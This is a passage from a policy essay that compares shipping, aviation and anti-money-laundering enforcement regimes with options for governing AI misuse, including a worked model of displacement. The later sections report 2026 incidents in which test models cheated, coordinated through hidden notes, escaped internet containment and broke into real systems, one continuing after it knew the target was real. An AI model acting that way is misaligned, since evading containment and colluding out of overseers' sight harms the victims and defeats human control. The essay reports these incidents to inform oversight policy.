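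Evidence on accidents is weaker still. *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes* (2007) used 183,819 inspections over six years and could measure an effect on very serious accidents but not on lesser ones. The 2025 review cites research that found a "very low" correlation between a ship's risk of detention and its risk of a serious incident. If that is right, inspectors may be choosing ships likely to fail an inspection rather than those likely to have a serious incident.

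TradeWinds, a shipping news service, reports that more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. Uninspected ships were more accident-prone than the rest only if they made up a smaller share of all ships than of those in serious incidents.

### Where the bad ships went

Some shipowners changed their ships' registration. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied six years of inspections of 7,500 ships. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, and those that had changed before were more likely to do so again. The broker ARDA similarly replaced journals on its list after Scopus dropped them.

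A ship's history is harder to escape than a manuscript's, though. A ship keeps one identification number for life, whatever its name or flag, and its detentions stay on record under that number. An owner who moves a ship from a black-listed flag to a grey-listed one improves only one part of its risk rating.

Owners could also choose lenient ports. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) analysed 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 and found significant differences in strictness between member states. But a ship has to go where its cargo is going, which limits the choice. After Montenegro joined the Paris MoU in July 2023, ships carrying cargo to mainland Europe had virtually no way to avoid a member port, according to the MoU's *Port State Control* (2024).

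Ships could still shift to other regions. In 2025 inspectors around the Black Sea detained ships in 6.78% of inspections, the highest rate there since 2007 (IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*), compared with 4.18% in the Paris region. Worse ships may have moved there, but stricter inspectors or the war between Russia and Ukraine could also explain the difference. To show that ships moved, researchers would have to track individual ships from one region to the other after a detention, which the ships' identification numbers should make possible.

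A country can join an inspection agreement and still inspect few ships. Mejia and colleagues found that Australia carried out 56% of the 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2009, and India 12%, which left less than a third for the other 16 members. A substandard ship that traded only between the ports that inspected less would have met few inspectors.

The regime has least power over ships that never dock in the region. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. At a meeting in Glasgow in May 2026, its committee also discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates (Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates*). These ships have moved outside the system, a more worrying kind of displacement than changing flags.

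### Grading the regulator behind the airline

Airlines also depend on their home state to check their safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits whether each state can enforce them. By the end of 2010 it had audited 93% of its members, whose airlines carried 99% of world air traffic, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. ICAO reported that the audit results correlated with accident rates. Wealth could explain much of that correlation, since rich countries tend to have newer aircraft and better-equipped airports as well as better regulators.

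ICAO can't ground an airline, so the pressure comes from countries where airlines want to land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a country can oversee its airlines (FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*). In November 2019 it lowered Malaysia to Category 2, the failing grade, which means a regulator is deficient in at least one area, such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspection procedures (FAA, 2019). Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but can't add any, and US airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own names.

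The EU's method is harsher. Since March 2006 it has published a list of airlines that it bans or restricts, which can include airlines that don't fly to Europe (European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*). By November 2009 the list covered every airline from 15 countries (AeroSafety World, 2010). The same article quotes a report adopted by the Commission that describes the list as "an efficient dissuasive measure". The Commission runs the list, so its praise is weak evidence without an independent comparison of accident rates before and after a ban.

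Some countries, including Indonesia and Kazakhstan, have got their airlines off the EU's list of banned airlines (Flight Safety Foundation's *EU Updates List of Banned Airlines*). But the EU has banned all of Nepal's airlines since 2013, regardless of their individual records, and a Saurya Airlines jet crashed fatally in July 2024. Nepal has had 20 accidents and more than 220 deaths since 2006, according to AirlineRatings' *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means*. Mountains and sudden changes of weather make flying there unusually dangerous, so the crashes don't prove that the ban failed. But a small airline that flies tourists to Everest loses little from the ban, and the ban doesn't protect passengers on its domestic flights.

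### Pressure with help attached

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both pressed and supported Mexico's aviation regulator. In May 2021 it lowered Mexico's safety rating to Category 2 and, in the same announcement, offered the regulator expertise and resources (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*). FAA specialists then worked with the regulator on the failings the FAA had found, and Mexico regained its top rating in September 2023.

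It is hard to tell how much the FAA's help contributed, because Mexico also had a strong commercial reason to fix things. Its airlines couldn't add routes to their most important foreign market. The penalty also hurt American airlines that sold seats on Mexican flights, so they wanted it to end too. The FAA also judged the results of its own assistance, and it measured the regulator's competence rather than accidents.

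The design still seems sensible because Mexican airlines kept their existing flights, and the income from them, while the regulator improved. Money and training can also fix most of the failings that lead to a Category 2 rating, which is not true of corruption.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the American cyber defence service that lost its federal funding in 2025, offered support without any such pressure. Local governments lost nothing immediately by ignoring its warnings, and most members left within a year of the free service ending. A town therefore has less reason to keep spending on cyber defence than a country whose airlines are waiting to expand.

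### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and checks whether countries meet them. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), about five experts visit the country for around ten working days, and the full FATF discusses their report at least 27 weeks later. The FATF puts countries with serious failings on its grey list if they agree to fix them and on its black list if they don't cooperate. In early 2021, the black list contained only Iran and North Korea.

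Grey-listing works through banks in other countries, which enter the list in their compliance systems and then examine payments more closely, cut credit or drop customers in the listed country. The listing itself doesn't forbid any transaction.

Gray-listing appears to have a large effect on capital flows. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They used lasso, a statistical method that selects the most relevant control variables from many candidates, to separate the effect of listing from other influences such as changes in American interest rates. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was listed. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of GDP.

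Earlier studies had mostly found small effects or none, and the newest estimate falls between those and the IMF paper's. In a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui used 86 countries and more kinds of data, and estimated the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. In an economy that produces $10 billion a quarter, that means $130 million to $260 million less coming in, compared with $760 million under the IMF paper's estimate. Either loss would be painful for a poor country. The lower range is probably a better guide to the effect of publishing the list itself, because the researchers tried to separate that effect from the drop that begins while a country is still under evaluation.

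Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after countries came off the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite research that linked being listed to cuts in development aid and in lending by international institutions, so a country can lose funding for better oversight just when it has to build it.

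None of this evidence measures whether criminals laundered less money. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that they studied pressure on formal finance, not the amount of crime. They also warn that some people may switch to informal transfer systems or stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. Kida and Paetzold looked for such a shift in the unexplained remainder of each country's international accounts. That remainder rose slightly when a country was listed, but by far less than recorded inflows fell, so most of the decline was a real loss of money coming in rather than a move to unrecorded channels.

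Critics also argue that the process rewards paperwork. Azinge-Egbiri and co-workers, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, think that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. Cambodia's record gives this some support. It was on the grey list in February 2021 and the FATF removed it two years later, yet by 2025 it was home to Huione Guarantee, the scam gangs' largest laundering market. One case can't settle the matter, and the reforms may have helped against other kinds of laundering. The FATF seems to recognise the problem, because the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 puts more weight on whether a country's controls work in practice.

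### What AI misuse has and lacks

Pressure worked in these fields when companies needed something that stronger states controlled. Ships have to unload, airlines have to land, and banks in poor countries need banks in rich ones to move dollars. Pressure achieved much less where companies could do without that access, as with Nepal's domestic flights and ships that don't dock in Europe.

Some AI misuse has to pass through a checkpoint, as ships pass through ports where they can be inspected. Fraudulent papers sold to people seeking promotion need to appear in journals listed in Scopus or Web of Science, but these indexes remove journals so rarely that the check is weak, like a port that inspects only a few ships a year. Scammers need a way to collect money. Attacks on computer networks are harder to control, because a criminal can reach a badly protected school directly from another continent.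 AI companies can refuse customers, but people can avoid these companies by running downloaded models.

Most AI misuse can't be tracked by anything like a ship's permanent number. A paper mill can resubmit a rejected manuscript under a new title with new authors, and a scam site can reopen under another name. Maupin and colleagues proposed that publishers keep a register of submissions, which would give manuscripts something closer to a ship's record. Port inspectors now struggle with fraudulent ship registrations, which suggests that offenders would soon try to fake manuscript records too.

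Inspectors in all three regimes also work for someone other than the institution they inspect. Journals, by contrast, mostly check their own submissions, and few of the bodies that evaluate AI in middle-power countries can act on what they find. Outside checks are possible, since researchers have audited millions of papers for invented references, but those researchers couldn't impose any consequences.

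It also matters who bears the penalty. When a port bans one ship, other ships under the same flag can still trade. Grey-listing lowers investment in a whole country, including in companies that have never laundered money. A database or AI company that treated everyone from a poorly governed country as suspect would make the same mistake with honest researchers and customers.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Ash Center, has proposed the FATF as a model for dealing with AI threats. In *Weaponized AI*, Wagman wants Western countries to lead in agreeing on baseline standards for safe AI development, with independent audits, regular reporting and enforcement. Companies everywhere would have the same obligations, so they would have less reason to look for lighter rules.

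The independent audits would supply what AI governance largely lacks, and the FATF shows that a body without armies or courts can make governments change their laws. But Wagman calls the FATF one of the most effective models for coordination without discussing whether it has reduced money laundering, and doesn't propose help for states that can't meet the standards or consider how listing harms them. The proposal also leaves out the source of the FATF's power, which is that foreign banks can cut off a listed country. An AI version would need suppliers willing to withhold something equally hard to replace, such as chips, computing power or access to the best models. Countries that already depend on foreign AI companies would be the easiest to punish, including those that had tried to write strict laws and lacked only the inspectors to enforce them.

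## Where should AI safety governance put its effort?

Governments, funders and companies have four main ways to reduce harm from AI. They can put safeguards at suppliers that many offenders use, such as AI developers. They can run defences centrally for institutions that can't afford their own. They can withhold something a weak institution needs until it meets a standard, as ports do with ships. Or they can supervise the few companies that build the most capable AI. Central defences would usually be the best use of a limited budget if misuse were always concentrated at weak institutions and offenders never moved, but some offenders do move, and some of the worst harm starts elsewhere.

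### Safeguards at the supplier

An upstream control protects institutions that do nothing. If a developer's model refuses to write a scam message, the school that would have received it needs no training or budget to stop it. AI developers favour this approach, at least for the products they release. After its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic argued in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour.

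Developers pay to build the filters, which can also block honest users. A security team's request for help exploiting a flaw looks much like a criminal's. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, Hugging Face responded with a Chinese model that it ran itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Defenders who run their own model don't depend on what a developer's safeguards allow.

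The main weakness of upstream controls is that attackers can also run downloadable models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those behind the break-in. If so, a developer's safeguards mostly give potential victims time to improve their defences.

Restricted models can also leak, even from a strong company, if a supplier with access has weak security. Within days of Claude Mythos Preview's limited release, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had got access to the model through a contractor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

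A developer that restricts access to a model also decides who can use it for defence. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the first partners for Mythos were organisations such as big technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic then added another 150. The direct help therefore went first to organisations that probably needed it least.

### Defences run for the weak

A shared service directs help to where the rate of misuse is highest. Its American advocates include Senator Mark Warner and the Center for Internet Security, which runs the cyber defence service MS-ISAC. Such a service needs funding every year, and most of MS-ISAC's members left when it began charging.

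Federal policy on this has been inconsistent. In June 2026, an executive order directed the US government to work with companies to protect public and private computer systems from outside threats, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), but MS-ISAC's federal funding had ended eight months earlier.

The main objection to protecting the weak is displacement, which would make the service's own records look better than the overall result.

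### How much displacement would change the choice?

If 100 weak institutions each had 10 incidents a year and 900 stronger ones each had 1, the weak institutions would account for 1,000 of the 1,900 incidents.

An upstream control that cuts every institution's rate by 20% prevents 200 incidents at the weak institutions and 180 at the others, or 380 in all. A shared service that halves the rate at the weak ones prevents 500 there. If d is the share of those 500 that happen somewhere else instead, the service really prevents

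500 × (1 − d)

This equals 380 when d is 0.24. Below 24% displacement the shared service prevents more incidents, and above it the upstream control does.

| Assumption | Prevented by upstream control | Prevented by shared service |
|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 380 | 500 |
| 24% of the service's gains move elsewhere | 380 | 380 |
| Half of the service's gains move elsewhere | 380 | 250 |
| The service reaches only 70 of the weak institutions | 380 | 350 |
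| A quarter of the control's gains vanish as offenders switch to other AI models | 285 | 500 |

Hardly anyone has measured this displacement rate for AI misuse. The 26% from the review of crime-prevention evaluations is just above the threshold, but it can't substitute for a displacement rate because it doesn't measure how much crime moved.

Without a measured rate at which misuse moves elsewhere, the best guide is how easily offenders can switch institutions. Pupils rarely can, so helping weak schools should mostly reduce cheating rather than move it elsewhere. Paper mills can switch easily, so controls at a database or dataset are more attractive, provided the mills can't do without that source.

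The fourth row of the table probably understates the problem with partial coverage. If the service protects 70 weak institutions, the 30 it leaves out are as easy to exploit as the 70 were, and they are the obvious place for offenders to go. If it protects all the weak institutions, offenders can only turn to stronger ones, where more attempts fail. Half the funding may therefore provide less than half the benefit.

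The example also assumes that all incidents are equally harmful. If an incident at a stronger institution did 1.67 times as much harm as one at a weak institution, the upstream control would prevent as much harm as the shared service even with no displacement, because 200 + 180 × 1.67 is about 500. Large companies can lose more money than small ones, but an incident at a clinic that can't afford to recover may do more lasting harm to patients than one at a bank with good backups does to customers.

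A funder can support both measures. Together they reduce incidents from 1,000 to 400 at the weak institutions and from 900 to 720 at the others, preventing 780 in total before accounting for any displacement. Adding the service to an existing upstream control prevents 400 more incidents, and adding the control to an existing service prevents 280 more.

### Conditions on access

Pressuring weaker institutions to meet a standard costs the public budget less than helping them meet it, because the institutions pay for compliance themselves. Shlomit Wagman has proposed one form of this pressure, AI standards modelled on the anti-money-laundering regime. The shipping and aviation regimes suggest that pressure works when weaker institutions need something that stronger ones control, and that it works better when combined with help.

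Suppose, in the invented example, that a database or bank demands better checks from the hundred weak institutions. Sixty comply and halve their incidents, which prevents 300 incidents. The other 40 don't have the staff to comply, so they lose access. This cuts off their honest employees, while their offenders may find another supplier. Pressure therefore works poorly on institutions that are unable to improve and better on those that are unwilling.

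Funders can attach conditions to money. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests paying countries as they reach agreed milestones in AI capacity. The idea comes from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which ties payments to targets and has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002. The UN also suggests that creditors cancel debts in exchange for investment in AI.

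Funding tied to milestones depends on choosing the right ones. A donor can easily check that a government has published an AI strategy or opened a computing centre, but it is harder to check that an agency investigates complaints. Milestones may therefore reward documents, as existing indices do. The countries with the fewest capable officials are also the most likely to miss their targets and lose money.

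### Harm that starts at the strongest institutions

None of these approaches would have stopped the most striking AI incidents of 2026, which began at two of the best-resourced AI companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems. Anthropic then checked its tests and found three break-ins.

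The OpenAI models were trying to cheat on a hacking test by finding the answers elsewhere. They left notes for each other on an improvised message board and shared ways of reaching the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the case falls outside the hypothesis, which is about people misusing AI.

OpenAI had money and expert staff but still missed the signs. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI admits that the managers who handled a related incident in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own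 models.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models had a simpler cause. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. The models were told to break into a fictional target and that they were offline, so they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the most recent of the three stopped once it realised this.

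The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not look for them until 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It had identified all three by the next day, so finding the breaches was evidently not hard for a company with Anthropic's resources.

The victims fit the hypothesis better than the AI companies do. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) highlights that failure. But one victim was a security company, whose malware scanner ran a malicious package that a Claude model had published. Hugging Face is also a capable technology company, and the agents used previously unknown flaws against it. Better defences at weak institutions would have prevented some of this damage but would not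 have addressed its source.

Oversight of the strongest developers is therefore a separate task, and incident rates are a poor guide to its value. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a leading developer causes an event as harmful as 100,000 ordinary incidents. The expected harm is equal to 1,000 incidents a year, as much as the hundred weak institutions suffer together. Oversight that halves the chance would prevent expected harm equal to 500 incidents a year, the same as the shared service. It would prevent the equivalent of 50 if the chance is 0.1%, and 2,500 if it is 5%. Nobody can measure that probability from past events, so people with different views of AI risk will reach very different estimates of what the oversight is worth.

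The calculation also leaves out one advantage of this kind of oversight: an inspector can visit six developers but not every journal, school and town hall.

### Who checks the developers?

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies. Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of yearly sales.

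The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the breaches happened. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the companies win that argument, the EU's rules would cover a model on sale to the public but might not cover a more dangerous one being tested, possibly without its usual safeguards.

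The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The Accord had no deadlines until the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

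Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves". The companies will also hire the auditors, so they could switch to a more lenient one, as some owners of poorly maintained ships may do with the organisations that certify their ships. Switching to a lenient auditor would be harder if auditors reported to a government, or if companies had to give public reasons for replacing them.

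Still, an outside auditor would probably have helped in both cases, provided it could see the logs of internal tests and not only the paperwork for released products. OpenAI's staff had the warning signs but misread them, and nobody had searched the records of Anthropic's breaches.

Strict oversight also has drawbacks. Developers warn that it will push their work abroad or help foreign rivals. There is little evidence that they would move, but a national regulator has no power over a foreign rival that reaches the same capability a few months later. A more immediate objection for fraud victims is that auditing OpenAI does nothing about scam compounds, so governments shouldn't fund audits by cutting programmes that target the compounds.

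### Who bears the burden?

Rules written for rich institutions can be too expensive for poorer ones. Complying with the EU AI Act might cost €400,000 for one system, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns €200 million and 20% for one that earns €2 million. The larger company can hire a lawyer, but the smaller one may leave the market. A university that must buy approved screening software can face a similar problem, as can a country that copies a law its officials can't administer.

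Labelling countries or institutions as prone to misuse also punishes people for where they work. Suppose that 5% of papers from one country are fabricated, compared with 1% elsewhere. A journal that refused every paper from that country would turn away 19 honest papers for each fabricated one, and would still miss the fabricated papers from everywhere else. Checking every manuscript for invented references takes little work and treats all authors alike.

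A label can also be self-fulfilling. Grey-listed countries lose foreign investment, and a university known for fraud may lose the honest collaborators and good students who would have improved it. Universities that investigate their own researchers also find more fraud, so they could look worse in a careless ranking.

But leaving weak institutions alone also harms honest people. In the invented example, weak institutions have ten times as many incidents as stronger ones. Trafficked workers remained in scam compounds while local authorities protected the owners. Honest researchers also lose out if editors start to distrust everyone from a country known for paper mills. Editors can do this without an official list, and the researchers have no way to appeal.

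Concerns about fairness should therefore lead authorities to choose better measures, not abandon the effort. They can penalise a particular paper, account or ship instead of a whole country. They can also pay for the checks they require, give institutions time to comply, and keep existing access open in the meantime, as American regulators did when they downgraded Mexico's aviation authority. Penalties should come with a clear process for lifting them, which informal distrust lacks.

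### What the money pays for

International programmes mostly fund the ability to use and build AI, and put rather little into catching misuse. The UN plan sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where almost nothing is in place, to tier 4, where companies train leading models. It defines a minimum capacity for every country: computing power, data, models, skills, a national AI strategy and a part in international cooperation. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

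The proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and some further. The UN worries that even if a planned $60 billion African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recent announcements, and that several announcements don't identify a source of money. If the Global Fund spent all its starting money on those 48 countries, each would get about $21 million to $62 million in total.

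The UN suggests that big technology platforms could voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion in transactions. The UN's model is a charge on airline tickets, which began in 2006 and took nearly two decades to raise over $2.5 billion for global health.

Funding has been slow to arrive. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July, the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, was still urging governments to set up the "proposed" fund. It also called for more technology transfer and national control over training data.

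It made the request at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which delegations from 163 countries attended (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The co-chairs concluded that countries need "capacity, not access alone", and listed institutional capacity among the persistent divides (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asked for a definition of capacity that includes human rights as well as technical skills. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

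UN agencies already run smaller programmes. The UN Development Programme assesses how ready countries are for AI, the International Telecommunication Union runs a coalition for AI skills, and UNESCO works on AI in the public sector. The Secretary-General wants more money and better coordination for all of them.

China is another possible source of help. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Poorer countries gain bargaining power when they can choose among several partners, but donors then find it harder to insist on conditions, because a government that dislikes one donor's terms can try another.

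Training for legislators and regulators is the closest the UN plan comes to building governance capacity. Legal frameworks for computer security, accountability and remedies for victims appear only in the step from tier 2 to tier 3, after the steps the fund would pay for. A country could therefore reach tier 1 without hiring anyone who can investigate AI-enabled fraud, just as its citizens and companies start using AI more. This follows from the fund's focus on economic development, and recipients may reasonably want computing power more than inspectors. But if a country agreed that it needed a complaints office or a fraud investigator, a small share of its grant would pay for one.

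### Data that would improve the choice

Funders could target money better if incident reports included denominators. Anthropic published a rare example, reporting break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic counted the break-ins itself, though it was discussing an outside review with the evaluation organisation METR. If other developers published the same figure, readers could tell whether one had more breaches because it was careless or because it ran more tests.

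Incident reports also need a common unit for counting. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor with an AI-generated description, covers all three break-ins by Anthropic's models. Researchers could count the same events as one incident by entry, three by victim or six by test run. France and other advanced economies had incident sharing on the agenda when they discussed AI in summer 2026, according to the think tank Brookings. A standard unit would be a good place to start. For misuse at journals, schools and town halls, reports should record the number of submissions, pupils or accounts, and whether the institution or an outsider found the problem.

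Measuring displacement takes a before-and-after study that includes institutions that received no help. In the invented example, displacement of 24% moves 120 incidents a year. If they spread evenly across the 900 stronger institutions, the yearly rate there rises only from 1 to 1.13 incidents per institution. In a sample of 90 of those institutions, the expected count would rise from 90 to 102, which could easily be chance. Across all 900, it would rise from 900 to 1,020, which would probably stand out. So even a careful study can miss enough displacement to reverse the choice between the two measures if it covers too few institutions.

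Shared services could produce such evidence at little extra cost. If a programme, such as a capped offer of defensive AI, has more eligible applicants than places, it can choose members by lottery within each region. Comparing winners with losers would show whether the service works, but it would look better than it is if offenders moved from winners to losers. To detect this, the programme could offer places to most applicants in some regions and to few in others, then compare the institutions left out in each. If those in the heavily protected regions suffered more incidents, offenders had probably moved to them. The method would work best for crimes that stay within a region, because an online attacker turned away in one region could strike anywhere.
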